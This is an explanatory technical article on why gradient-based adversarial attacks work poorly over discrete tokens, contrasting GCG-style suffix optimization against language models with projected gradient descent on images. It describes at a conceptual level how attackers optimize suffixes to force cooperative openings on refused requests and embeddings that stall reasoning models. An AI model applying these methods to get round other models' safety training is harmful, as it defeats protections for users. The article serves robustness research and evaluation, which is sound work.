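# Why gradient-based attacks are harder and costlier over discrete tokens

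## How an optimization attack on a language model is set up

An optimization attack on a language model is an automated search for an input that makes the model produce an output the attacker has chosen. The attacker defines a loss, a number that falls as the model gets closer to producing that output, and repeatedly changes the input to lower it. Security researchers also run these attacks, because ordinary test questions show little about how a model behaves on the worst inputs.

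Optimization attacks come from computer vision. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, credits two research groups with discovering independently in 2013 that gradient optimization can find small changes to an image that make a neural network misclassify it. Language models are also neural networks, and the same mathematics applies to most of their internal computation, but difficulties start at the input.

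### From text to next-token probabilities

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into these tokens. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) uses the example "My grandma makes the best apple pie." This sentence is 36 units long when split into characters and 7 when split into words. Splitting text into characters makes sequences very long, while splitting it into words requires a huge vocabulary and still fails on any word outside it. Practical systems use a compromise in which a common word usually has its own token, a rarer word is split into segments such as "pre" or "ing", and single characters are included so that every word can be spelled out.

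Each token has an ID number, and the model receives a list of these numbers. The numbers are only labels, so token 4,018 is no closer in meaning to token 4,017 than to any other.

The size of a model's vocabulary is the number of alternatives an attacker has at every position in the prompt, and vocabularies have grown. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, has 32,000 tokens, and its successor Llama 3 has 128,256, according to Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*. The older vocabulary came mainly from English and other European languages and split text in other languages into too many tokens (*Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*, 2026). English tokens also became longer, from an average of 3.17 characters to 3.94 (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Some newer models have even larger vocabularies, and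 *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) lists 262,144 tokens for Google's Gemma 3.

The model represents each token as a vector of real numbers, called the token's embedding. These embeddings are the columns of one large table, the embedding matrix. In the largest Llama 3 model, each embedding has 16,384 entries, and the whole matrix holds about 2.1 billion numbers. When the model receives a prompt, it first looks up the column for each token ID.

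Many layers of arithmetic then transform these vectors. At the end, the model multiplies the last vector by another matrix and obtains one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_V$ into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{\ell_v}}{\sum_{u=1}^{V} e^{\ell_u}}$$

With a vocabulary of only three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the model's probabilities for the next token would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. To write text, the system picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again.

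### How a table lookup acquires a gradient

A gradient gives the rate at which a calculation's result changes when each number that goes into it changes slightly. To train a model, developers compute the gradient of a loss with respect to the model's weights and use it to adjust them. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and wants the gradient with respect to the input.

The loss has no gradient with respect to a token ID because the embedding lookup takes a whole number and returns the matching column of the table. There is no column 4,017.3, so the loss is undefined when the ID increases by a fraction.

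The way round this is to write the same operation differently. A one-hot vector is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 at one token's place and 0 everywhere else. Let $x$ be such a vector, $E$ the embedding matrix and $e_v$ the embedding of token $v$. Then

$$E x = \sum_{v=1}^{V} x_v \, e_v$$

Multiplying the embedding matrix by a one-hot vector gives exactly the column that the lookup would have returned, because all terms but one are zero. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) uses this equivalence to find prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside a model, rather than to attack it. The paper notes that multiplying by a matrix is differentiable, while indexing a table is not. The vector's entries can also be fractions. Half of one token and half of another gives the average of their embeddings, which corresponds to no text, but the later layers process it like any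 other vector. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) calls this an implicit relaxation, in which entries that could only be 0 or 1 can now take any value in between.

The gradient itself follows from the chain rule. Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to the embedding at some position. As *TAO-Attack* (2026) derives it, the slope for token $v$ at that position is the dot product

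$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_v} = g \cdot e_v$$

For example, suppose the vocabulary is "cat", "dog" and "sun", with embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). The prompt currently contains "dog", and the gradient at its embedding is $g = (2, -1)$. The slopes are 2 for "cat", −1 for "dog" and −3 for "sun". Moving a little weight from "dog" to "sun" therefore lowers the loss at a rate of 2 per unit of weight, and moving it to "cat" raises the loss at a rate of 3. The attacker learns this without trying either word in the prompt. Strictly, though, these rates apply only to a very small shift of weight, and replacing "dog" with "sun" shifts all of it.

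### The loss and the suffix

What remains is to say what the attacker is minimizing. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents design new attack algorithms, gives the standard definition. The attacker fixes a target, a sequence of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_T$ that the model is supposed to produce. The token-forcing loss is the negative log-probability that the model gives to this target:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p\left(t_i \mid \mathcal{T}(x),\, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}\right)$$

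Here $x$ is the part of the input that the attacker can change, and $\mathcal{T}(x)$ is everything the model sees before it answers, including any system instructions and the user's question. The loss would be zero if the model were certain to produce the target. Suppose a harmless target has two tokens. If the model gives the first a probability of 0.5 and the second, given the first, a probability of 0.1, the whole target has a probability of 5% and the loss is about 3.0. If a better input raises the two probabilities to 0.9 and 0.8, the target's probability rises to 72% and the loss falls to 0.33.

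The attacker already knows the target, so they can feed the prompt and the target into the model together. A single run then returns the probability of each target token given the tokens before it, without generating any text.

An attack usually changes only an adversarial suffix, a short run of tokens at the end of the prompt. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) optimized 20 tokens in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, and *Claudini* uses 15 in one experiment and 30 in another. With 32,000 options for each token, there are about 10<sup>90</sup> possible 20-token suffixes, too many to try them all.

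In attacks on a model's safety training, the target is usually a cooperative opening, a stand-in for the full answer the attacker wants. The opening does not guarantee that answer. Geisler and colleagues show a case where the model gave the forced opening a probability above 60% and then completed the answer harmlessly.

### What the attacker can see

The attack requires a backward calculation through the model, which the attacker can run only with the model's weights. Having the weights and gradients is called white-box access, as opposed to black-box access, where the attacker has only the outputs. NIST's definition of white-box access also includes knowledge of the training data and any defences, though the weights are what the attacker needs to compute the gradient. NIST studies this generous assumption because it tests a system against the worst-case adversary.

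With black-box access, some services return probabilities or other scores with their answers, and others return only the answer. An attacker who has scores can measure whether a change to the prompt helped, even without a gradient to suggest the change. Users can sometimes recover probabilities that a service doesn't report. Nazir and colleagues describe how a user can work out the probability of a chosen next token when the interface reports only the top token's probability but lets users raise or lower individual tokens' scores. An attacker without access to a model's weights can also run the optimization on an open model and try the result on the closed one, as Zou and colleagues did.

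### What counts as success

Papers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempted cases in which an attack produces the output it seeks, as judged by a stated test. The rate can depend heavily on that test. Zou and colleagues used one test that required the model to output an exact string and another that required it to make a reasonable attempt at a request it would normally refuse. AutoPrompt, an older search method they ran for comparison, scored 25% on the first and 95% on the second against the same 7-billion-parameter model, Vicuna. The two tasks differ in more than the judging, but either figure alone would give an incomplete picture of the method.

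Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of these rates do not hold up. One problem is that the methods compared may get different numbers of tries. They examine a study that reported 89% for its own method and 31% for a gradient-based attack. The study counted a request as broken by its own method if any of 392 sampled answers succeeded, but allowed the gradient-based attack only one answer per request. The extra tries are a large advantage, because a prompt that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries.

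The judge is another problem, since it is often itself a language model and makes mistakes. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both truly fail half the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. If the judge's errors lean in different directions on the two systems, it can report 60% for one and 46% for the other. Success rates from different papers are therefore poor evidence about which attack is stronger unless the targets, the number of tries and the judge all match.

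### Why cost is counted in passes

A forward pass runs the model from tokens to probabilities and then to the loss. A backward pass uses the intermediate results of a forward pass and applies the chain rule from the loss back through the same layers to the input. It computes all the slopes at once, which is 640,000 slopes for a 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000. To learn as much by testing every single-token replacement, an attacker would need about 640,000 forward passes.

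The usual rule of thumb is that a forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and a backward pass in training takes about four. Half of those four compute gradients for the weights, which an attacker does not need. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a forward pass therefore takes about 14 billion operations per token. The attack's other steps, such as sorting gradient values and drawing random candidates, take very little compute by comparison. The number of passes, together with the model's size and the length of the input, is therefore a fair measure of the compute an attack uses, and a better one than hours, which depend on the hardware.

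A fixed compute budget makes different algorithms comparable. *Claudini* gives every method the same number of arithmetic operations, 10<sup>17</sup> in its basic experiment, where a 15-token suffix must make the model output 10 random tokens. On a 7-billion-parameter model, this is enough for somewhat under 300,000 forward passes, and each method can divide the budget between forward and backward passes in any proportion.

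The best-known attack, the greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) search of Zou and colleagues, ran for 500 steps in their experiments. Each step computed the gradient once and then tested 512 candidate suffixes with forward passes, for a total of 500 backward passes and 256,000 trials. Nearly all of those trials would be unnecessary if the gradient reliably showed which suffix to use next.

Attackers of image classifiers do not need one-hot vectors, because pixel values are continuous and so distances and gradients are straightforward to compute. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018), a survey of the field, drew this contrast with text, for which it was unclear how to compute either. One-hot vectors make it possible to compute an exact gradient for text, but that gradient is much less useful than it is for images. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study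 of attacks on published defences, still described gradient-based methods over tokens as brittle.

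## Projected gradient descent on pixels and why it works

An attacker working on an image can usually skip the trials that take up most of GCG's compute. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel, and the attacker changes all of them at once. The loss then changes by roughly the amount the gradient predicts, so the attacker has little need to compare alternatives.

An image classifier takes a list of numbers as input. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 of them, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The classifier computes one score per class, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as in a language model. The attacker usually tries to raise the loss on the correct label, whereas the attacker lowers the token-forcing loss, so the signs in the formulas are reversed.

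### One large step

The attacker may change the image only slightly, since otherwise they could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. Researchers usually define "slightly" with a norm ball, the set of all images within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. They mostly use two distances. The maximum-change distance, $\ell_\infty$, is the largest change to any single pixel value. The Euclidean distance, $\ell_2$, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

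Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method for the maximum-change ball. It takes a single step from the original image $x$ with correct label $y$:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right)$$

Every value moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were exactly linear inside the ball, no other allowed change would raise it more, because each value would contribute to the loss separately and each can move by up to $\varepsilon$ within the ball regardless of the others.

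Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to support an explanation of why small changes are so effective. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the step changes the score by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input changes by more. With an average weight size of 0.01 and an $\varepsilon$ of 8/255, the score changes by about 0.96 for 3,072 inputs and by about 47 for the 150,528 inputs of a 224-by-224 colour image. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights are equally large, choosing the signs at random typically changes the 3,072-input model's score by less than 0.02.

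For logistic regression, a linear classifier, the method finds the most damaging change exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to raise such a model's error rate in telling handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%, with $\varepsilon$ at a quarter of the brightness range. Neural networks are not linear, but many of their components behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the same $\varepsilon$ gave one neural network an error rate of 89.4%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 gave another network an error rate of 87.15%.

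### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the one large step with several small ones and computes a new gradient before each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a random point in the ball and repeat the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

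where $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\mathcal{S}$ is the ball around the original image. A step can leave the ball, and the projection $\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}$ then replaces the result with the nearest point inside. For the maximum-change ball, this means cutting off whatever exceeds the limit, one value at a time:

$$\Pi(z)_i = \min\left(\max(z_i,\; x_i - \varepsilon),\; x_i + \varepsilon\right)$$

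For the Euclidean ball, the attacker shrinks the whole change by a common factor:

$$\Pi(z) = x + \min\left(1, \frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert z - x \rVert_2}\right)(z - x)$$

In a Euclidean ball, the attacker steps along the gradient, scaled to the chosen length, rather than along the signs of its components. In both cases, the attacker clips the result to the valid range of pixel values.

For example, suppose three pixel values on the 0 to 255 scale start at 120, 64 and 254, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. Earlier steps have moved them to 127, 61 and 254. The gradient is now (0.03, −0.05, 0.01), so the next step gives 129, 59 and 256. The budget limits the first value to 128 and the scale limits the third to 255, so the projection gives 128, 59 and 255. The estimated increase in loss, based on the gradient, is 0.18 for the full step and 0.14 for the projected step.

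Suppose instead that the budget is a Euclidean distance of 8, and that after a step the three values differ from the originals by 6, −8 and 0. The distance is 10, so the projection multiplies each change by 0.8, which gives 4.8, −6.4 and 0.

Mądry and colleagues compared the two attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 out of 255. They attacked three copies of the same large network. One was trained normally, and the other two were trained on attacked images, which is called adversarial training. The table gives the share of test images that each network still classified correctly.

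| Training | No attack | One large step | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Images from the one-step attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Images from PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

On the ordinary network, seven small steps lowered accuracy nearly as much as twenty did. The network trained against the one-step attack scored better under that attack than on clean images, because the attack produces such a narrow set of changes that the network can learn to recognize them. But it misclassified every image under PGD. Researchers who had tried only the one-step attack would have concluded that this network was extremely robust.

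Gradient steps can get stuck at a local maximum, a point where no small change raises the loss although a better point exists elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images from each dataset. The runs ended at many different points with almost the same loss, so an attacker usually needs only one or a few runs. More steps and starting points still help a little. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, 40 steps from one starting point left an accuracy of 93.2%, and 100 steps from each of 20 starting points lowered it to 89.3%.

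### How many steps an evaluation takes

Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 they used 7 for training and 20 for their hardest test. Twenty steps take 20 forward and 20 backward passes, less than a thousandth of what GCG takes in its original setting. Recent work still uses similar numbers. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports results for 20 and 100 steps.

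Some image attacks need much more computation. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. To compare ways of setting up this search, they ran 10,000 gradient steps for each of 20 values of a constant that weighs the size of the change against the loss. Most of these steps were a precaution, since 1,000 steps came within 5% of the optimum 92% of the time.

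The attack's design matters more than the number of steps. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identify the fixed step size as one of two common faults in PGD evaluations. Their variant, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of $2\varepsilon$ and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the image with the highest loss so far.

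The other fault is in the usual loss, the negative log-probability of the correct class. When a classifier is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of this loss is so close to zero that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of the classifier's decisions, and some defences hide gradients this way without making the model more robust. Croce and Hein proposed a loss that divides one difference between scores by another, so the constant cancels out.

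The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. With the usual loss, the best fixed-step version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% over 43 models, and Auto-PGD left 54.00%. Switching Auto-PGD to the new loss lowered the average to 48.53%.

### An agreed budget and a standard test

A norm ball sets the same rules for the attacker and the defender. The attacker wins by finding an image in the ball that the model mislabels, which a program can check without a judge. Robust accuracy measures the defender's success as the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Two defences are comparable if they face the same attack with the same $\varepsilon$ on the same images.

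Croce and Hein built a standard test called AutoAttack on these rules. It combines four attacks and has no settings for the user to choose. The first runs Auto-PGD once with the usual loss, and the second runs it nine times with the new loss, each time targeting a different wrong class. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label, again for nine classes. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that makes random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries. Each white-box run takes 100 steps, so one image can require 1,900 gradient steps in addition to the 5,000 queries. An image counts as broken if any of the attacks succeeds.

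Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 defended models from published papers, excluding randomised defences. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported for all but one model, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 of them. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

AutoAttack is still the standard tool in 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), though researchers sometimes shorten it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and uses 40 steps instead of 100, which makes the reported accuracies about 0.5% higher. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by their results under AutoAttack. The best model on its CIFAR-10 list, where the newest entries date from 2024, has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at a budget of 8/255, compared with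 44.04% for the model of Mądry and colleagues and 0.0% for an undefended one.

For most models on this list, nobody has found an attack that lowers robust accuracy much further. According to RobustBench, a newer attack lowered the robust accuracy of the best model for CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, only from 42.67% to 42.66%. The exceptions are mostly defences with unusual components. One keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, and its robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% after 30 runs of Square Attack.

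Software errors can also make a model look robust. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attack implementations in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, giving each the same number of forward and backward passes. Auto-PGD was among the strongest, but on CIFAR-10 its score for closeness to the best known attack was 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, because the libraries differed in details such as the loss function and the number of restarts.

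The budget is a convention. It assumes that every image in the ball keeps its original class, which is only approximately true. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) asked people to classify images produced by AutoAttack, and their answers matched the original label about 90% of the time. In the remaining tenth, the attack had changed the image so much that the label no longer fit. A classifier could therefore get a perfect score on this test only by giving some answers that people would consider wrong.

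### Why the steps add up

PGD takes little compute because its steps are small enough for the gradient to predict their effect, the allowed set is convex and has a simple projection formula, and the projection keeps most of the progress from each step.

The gradient gives a linear approximation of the loss, which becomes more accurate as the step gets smaller. Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Homotopy*, point out that the one-step method and PGD both choose the best possible change for this approximation, and that the small balls used for images keep it precise. Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from each of 1,000 MNIST and 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images to its adversarial version, and found that the score of the wrong class rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The approximation failed over the full budget for the network that resisted the one-step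 attack. The first gradient was a poor guide to a step of 8, but PGD broke the network completely by taking steps of 2 and computing a fresh gradient each time.

A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Both kinds of ball are convex, and so is the range of valid pixel values. Projection takes only a few operations per value, which is negligible next to a pass through the network. How the limits are enforced hardly matters. Carlini and Wagner tried three ways of keeping pixel values in the valid range, and with one of their best loss functions all three succeeded on every MNIST image. The average change needed, in Euclidean distance, was 3.41 with projection and 3.47 with a change of variables that rules out invalid values.

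The projection also cannot undo a step that was making progress. With the maximum-change ball this is easy to see, because clipping can shorten the move of a pixel value but never reverse it. For convex sets in general there is a short proof. Let $g$ be the gradient at the current point $x^t$, and let $p$ be the projection of $x^t + \alpha g$. Because $p$ is the nearest allowed point and the set is convex, the direction from $p$ to $x^t$ makes an angle of at least 90° with the direction from $p$ to the unprojected point. Written as a dot product and rearranged, this gives

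$$g \cdot (p - x^t) \;\geq\; \frac{\lVert p - x^t \rVert^2}{\alpha}$$

The left side is the rise in loss that the linear approximation predicts for the projected step, and it is positive whenever the step moves the point. If the projection returns the point to where it was, no allowed direction raises the loss to first order, and the search has converged.

### Stored pixels are discrete too

An ordinary image file stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a fractional result from PGD has to be rounded before the image is saved. The set of possible images is therefore finite, just like the set of possible prompts, so PGD doesn't work on images simply because pixel values are continuous.

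Rounding does little harm because the levels are close together. On a scale from 0 to 1 they are 1/255 apart, so rounding moves a value by at most 1/510, which is one sixteenth of a budget of 8/255. Under the linear approximation, even if every value were rounded the wrong way, rounding would cancel at most one sixteenth of the largest rise the budget allows. Values the attack has pushed to the edge of the budget are already at one of the levels, so rounding doesn't change them.

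An attacker can also avoid fractions. If PGD starts from the stored image without a random offset and takes steps of 2 with a budget of 8, every value stays a whole number. The attack is then a search over a discrete set, and the gradient guides it just as well. Carlini and Wagner ran an attack of this kind with steps of 1/256, almost exactly one level, and it produced the chosen wrong label in every case they tried on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

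Rounding matters when the change is about as small as the gap between adjacent pixel values. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) explain in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* that an attack on the classifier ResNet-18 can succeed with changes so weak that rounding partly destroys them, and the saved image is no longer adversarial. Carlini and Wagner met the same problem with their smallest changes. They always managed to repair the rounded image by changing one pixel value at a time and keeping the changes that helped.

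Bonnet and colleagues use the gradient to decide how to round each value. If each value can go either up or down to the next whole number, a 224-by-224 colour image has $2^{150{,}528}$ possible roundings, far too many to search. But all of them lie so close to the unrounded image that the linear approximation still holds, so each value contributes separately. The search becomes 150,528 independent choices between two numbers, which a computer can make almost instantly. The method then runs the network to check that the rounded image still works. If it does not, the method adjusts the balance between fooling the classifier and avoiding detection. *DMS* (2024) also uses the gradient to choose the direction of rounding.

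Coarser levels would make the attack harder. MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, and one network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist PGD learned to exploit this. Its first layer compares each pixel with a few thresholds, so brightening a dark pixel has no effect unless it crosses one of them. The thresholds were not a sufficient defence by themselves. When the researchers built such features into networks by hand, PGD made those networks misclassify every test image.

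If the file format itself were coarse, the attacker could not work around it. With only 16 levels, neighbouring values would be 17/255 apart. Rounding could move a value by more than the budget of 8/255, and the only storable image inside the ball would be the original.

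## Why token space has no small steps and no useful projection

PGD works on images because its steps are small, the allowed set is convex, and the projection keeps most of each step's progress. A prompt meets none of these conditions. Each position must contain one of the model's token embeddings, which for Llama 2 are 32,000 separate points. The point halfway between two embeddings is almost never a token embedding, so the set is not convex, and the smallest possible step is replacing one token with another.

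### The nearest token

An attacker can still copy the pixel method literally. They take a gradient step from the current token's embedding, which leads to a point $z$ that usually belongs to no token. They then replace it with the closest embedding in the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$:

$$\Pi(z) = e_{v^*}, \qquad v^* = \arg\min_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \lVert z - e_v \rVert_2$$

Projecting an embedding onto the nearest token embedding is always possible and takes little computation. With 32,000 tokens and 4,096 entries per embedding, finding the nearest token takes about 260 million operations per position, or about 2% of what a 7-billion-parameter model needs per token in a forward pass. Belinkov and Glass trace the idea to a 2016 paper by Papernot and colleagues. *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* (2023) adds the option of projecting only onto tokens the attacker is willing to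 use.

A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens with two-entry embeddings, and the loss at a point $(u, v)$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(u, v) = 1 - u - 0.9v + 2.5uv$$

The search starts at token A. The table compares each token's true loss with the loss that the gradient at A predicts for it.

| Token | Embedding | Predicted loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
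| B | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| D | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.6 |

The gradient at A is (−1, −0.9), so a descent step goes in the direction (1, 0.9). With a step size of 0.3, the search moves to (0.3, 0.27), which lowers the loss to 0.66. But the nearest token is still A, so the projection undoes the whole step. The gradient at A has not changed, so the next step will be the same. The search is stuck at A, although two of the other three tokens are much better.

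With a step size of 0.8, the search moves to (0.8, 0.72), and the nearest token is D. The gradient-based prediction of the loss at D was −0.9, but the true loss is 1.6, the highest of the four tokens. The error comes from the term $2.5uv$, which is zero whenever $u$ or $v$ is zero. It therefore has no effect on B or C, whose predictions are exact, and adds nothing to the gradient at A.

Step sizes between 0.5 and about 0.56 would have led to B, the best token, but the attacker can't tell this from the gradient at A. The search would also succeed if it could stay at points between the tokens. If the attacker only requires $u$ and $v$ to stay between 0 and 1 and uses a step size of 0.1, the gradient recomputed along the way includes the effect of $2.5uv$. The search then turns towards B and reaches it after 16 steps. Continuous relaxations use this idea by allowing mixtures of tokens during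 the search.

### What is left of the guarantee

For a convex set, a projected step always improves the linear approximation of the loss, and a search that stops moving has converged. Part of this survives for tokens. Let $x$ be the current token's embedding, $g$ the gradient there and $p$ the projection of $x - \alpha g$. The current token is itself in the vocabulary, so $p$ must be at least as close to $x - \alpha g$ as $x$ is. Squaring both distances and rearranging gives

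$$g \cdot (p - x) \;\leq\; -\frac{\lVert p - x \rVert^2}{2\alpha}$$

The left side is the change in loss predicted from the gradient, so the predicted loss always falls when the token changes. The bound is half as strong as the one for convex sets. For the step from A to D, it implies a predicted drop of at least 1.25, and the predicted drop is 1.9, but the true loss rises by 0.6. The bound applies only to the linear approximation, which is reliable for short moves, but every move between tokens is long.

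The same inequality implies that the search can reach a new token only if the gradient step is at least half as long as the distance to that token. A step too short to reach any other token returns the search to where it started, however steep the loss is. A search that stops moving may therefore have taken too short a step rather than converged.

Tokens are also thinly spread through embedding space. Llama 3 has roughly $2^{17}$ tokens, enough to fill a grid with two levels per entry in only 17 dimensions, but the largest model's embeddings have 16,384 dimensions. With stored pixels, by contrast, there is always a valid image close to any point a gradient step reaches.

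Wang and colleagues treat token space as discrete in the topological sense, meaning each token is isolated from the others. They expect linear approximations to be poor over the distances between tokens, and they found that token gradients were only marginally better than random choice.

### Rounding in real models

Attackers have run into both failures. *Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) describes a search that updates all the embeddings in a sentence and then projects each to the closest token by cosine similarity, which compares directions and ignores lengths. When the projected sentence is one the search has already visited, the gradients are the same as before and the search repeats itself. The attack avoids this by projecting only when the result is a new sentence, and otherwise it keeps updating the embeddings in continuous space.

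Projecting to tokens only at the end of optimization can also work badly. A soft prompt is a series of embeddings that a developer optimizes without requiring them to match any tokens. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) cites earlier evidence that replacing a well-trained soft prompt with its nearest tokens makes it perform much worse.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined this loss of effect in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*. They optimized a single embedding that, when placed before a maths problem, kept a reasoning model from finishing its answer. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the attack worked on all 50 test problems. Without it, the model ran to the 4,000-token limit on 2% of them. When they replaced the embedding with the nearest real token, the attack loss typically returned to its level before optimization.

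They then tried to find an embedding that would still work after rounding. First they added random noise at every optimization step to make the embedding less sensitive to being moved. The optimization still converged with noise ten times as large as the typical spread of the model's embedding entries, but the loss after projection stayed high. They suspected that the embedding had drifted too far from any token, so they projected it every 300 steps and resumed from there. The loss jumped at each projection and recovered afterwards, but the jumps did not get smaller. Using other distance measures and reducing the number of dimensions did not help either. In the end they wrote the embedding into the model's embedding table, which requires control over the model.

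These experiments show that the nearest token is a poor substitute for an optimized embedding, but another token might have worked. With only one position to fill, an attacker could check by trying the whole vocabulary, though this quickly becomes impossible with longer inputs.

### How large the search is

With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are $32{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{90}$, possible 20-token suffixes, but swapping one token can reach only 640,000 of them. Swapping two tokens at once gives about 195 billion options. With Llama 3's vocabulary, there are about 2.6 million one-token swaps and $10^{102}$ suffixes. GCG's 256,000 trials in its original setting were too few to test every one-token swap from its starting point.

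Images offer even more options, with up to $10^{3780}$ allowed versions of a 32-by-32 colour image at a budget of 8, but the gradient gives useful information about all of them at once. The gradient at the current suffix is little help in judging most other suffixes, so the attacker has to run the model on each one to learn how good it is.

### What NP-hardness means here

Complexity theory defines difficulty more formally. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the problem's size. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as everything in NP, and those that also belong to NP are NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

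*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a prompt made of real tokens can bring a given transformer to a given loss. This holds even for a single input with a single desired output. Finding the best prompt is NP-hard.

An older proof, in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019), helps explain the difficulty. It starts from the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. Each number becomes a word that an attacker can keep or replace. Keeping the word adds its number to a total, replacing it adds zero, and the attacker tries to get the total as close as possible to the target. An algorithm that always found the best set of replacements would therefore also solve subset sum.

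Suppose four words contribute 3, 7, 12 and 14 to a total, and the attacker must choose which to keep so that the total is 19. The answer is to keep 7 and 12. If the attacker could keep fractions of words, the problem would be trivial, because keeping 19/36 of each word also gives 19. But rounding those fractions to the nearest whole number keeps all four words, for a total of 36. The loss, which is the squared distance from the target, is smooth and convex, so the difficulty comes entirely from having to keep or replace whole words.

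NP-hardness is a worst-case result, so it is much weaker evidence about attacks on actual models. The hard cases may be networks built to encode a puzzle, and trained language models need not resemble them. An attacker also needs only a suffix that works, not the best one. Finding the exact worst-case image in a norm ball is also NP-hard for general neural networks, yet PGD breaks undefended classifiers in a few steps.

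The theory describes how running time grows with problem size. Trying every suffix of exactly 20 tokens takes polynomial time, because $V^{20}$ is a polynomial in the vocabulary size $V$, but no computer could finish the search. So the hardness results don't protect a model, and the search would be impractical even without them. Under the usual assumption, they do rule out a fast method that is guaranteed to find a working prompt of any length whenever one exists.

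### When greedy search has a guarantee

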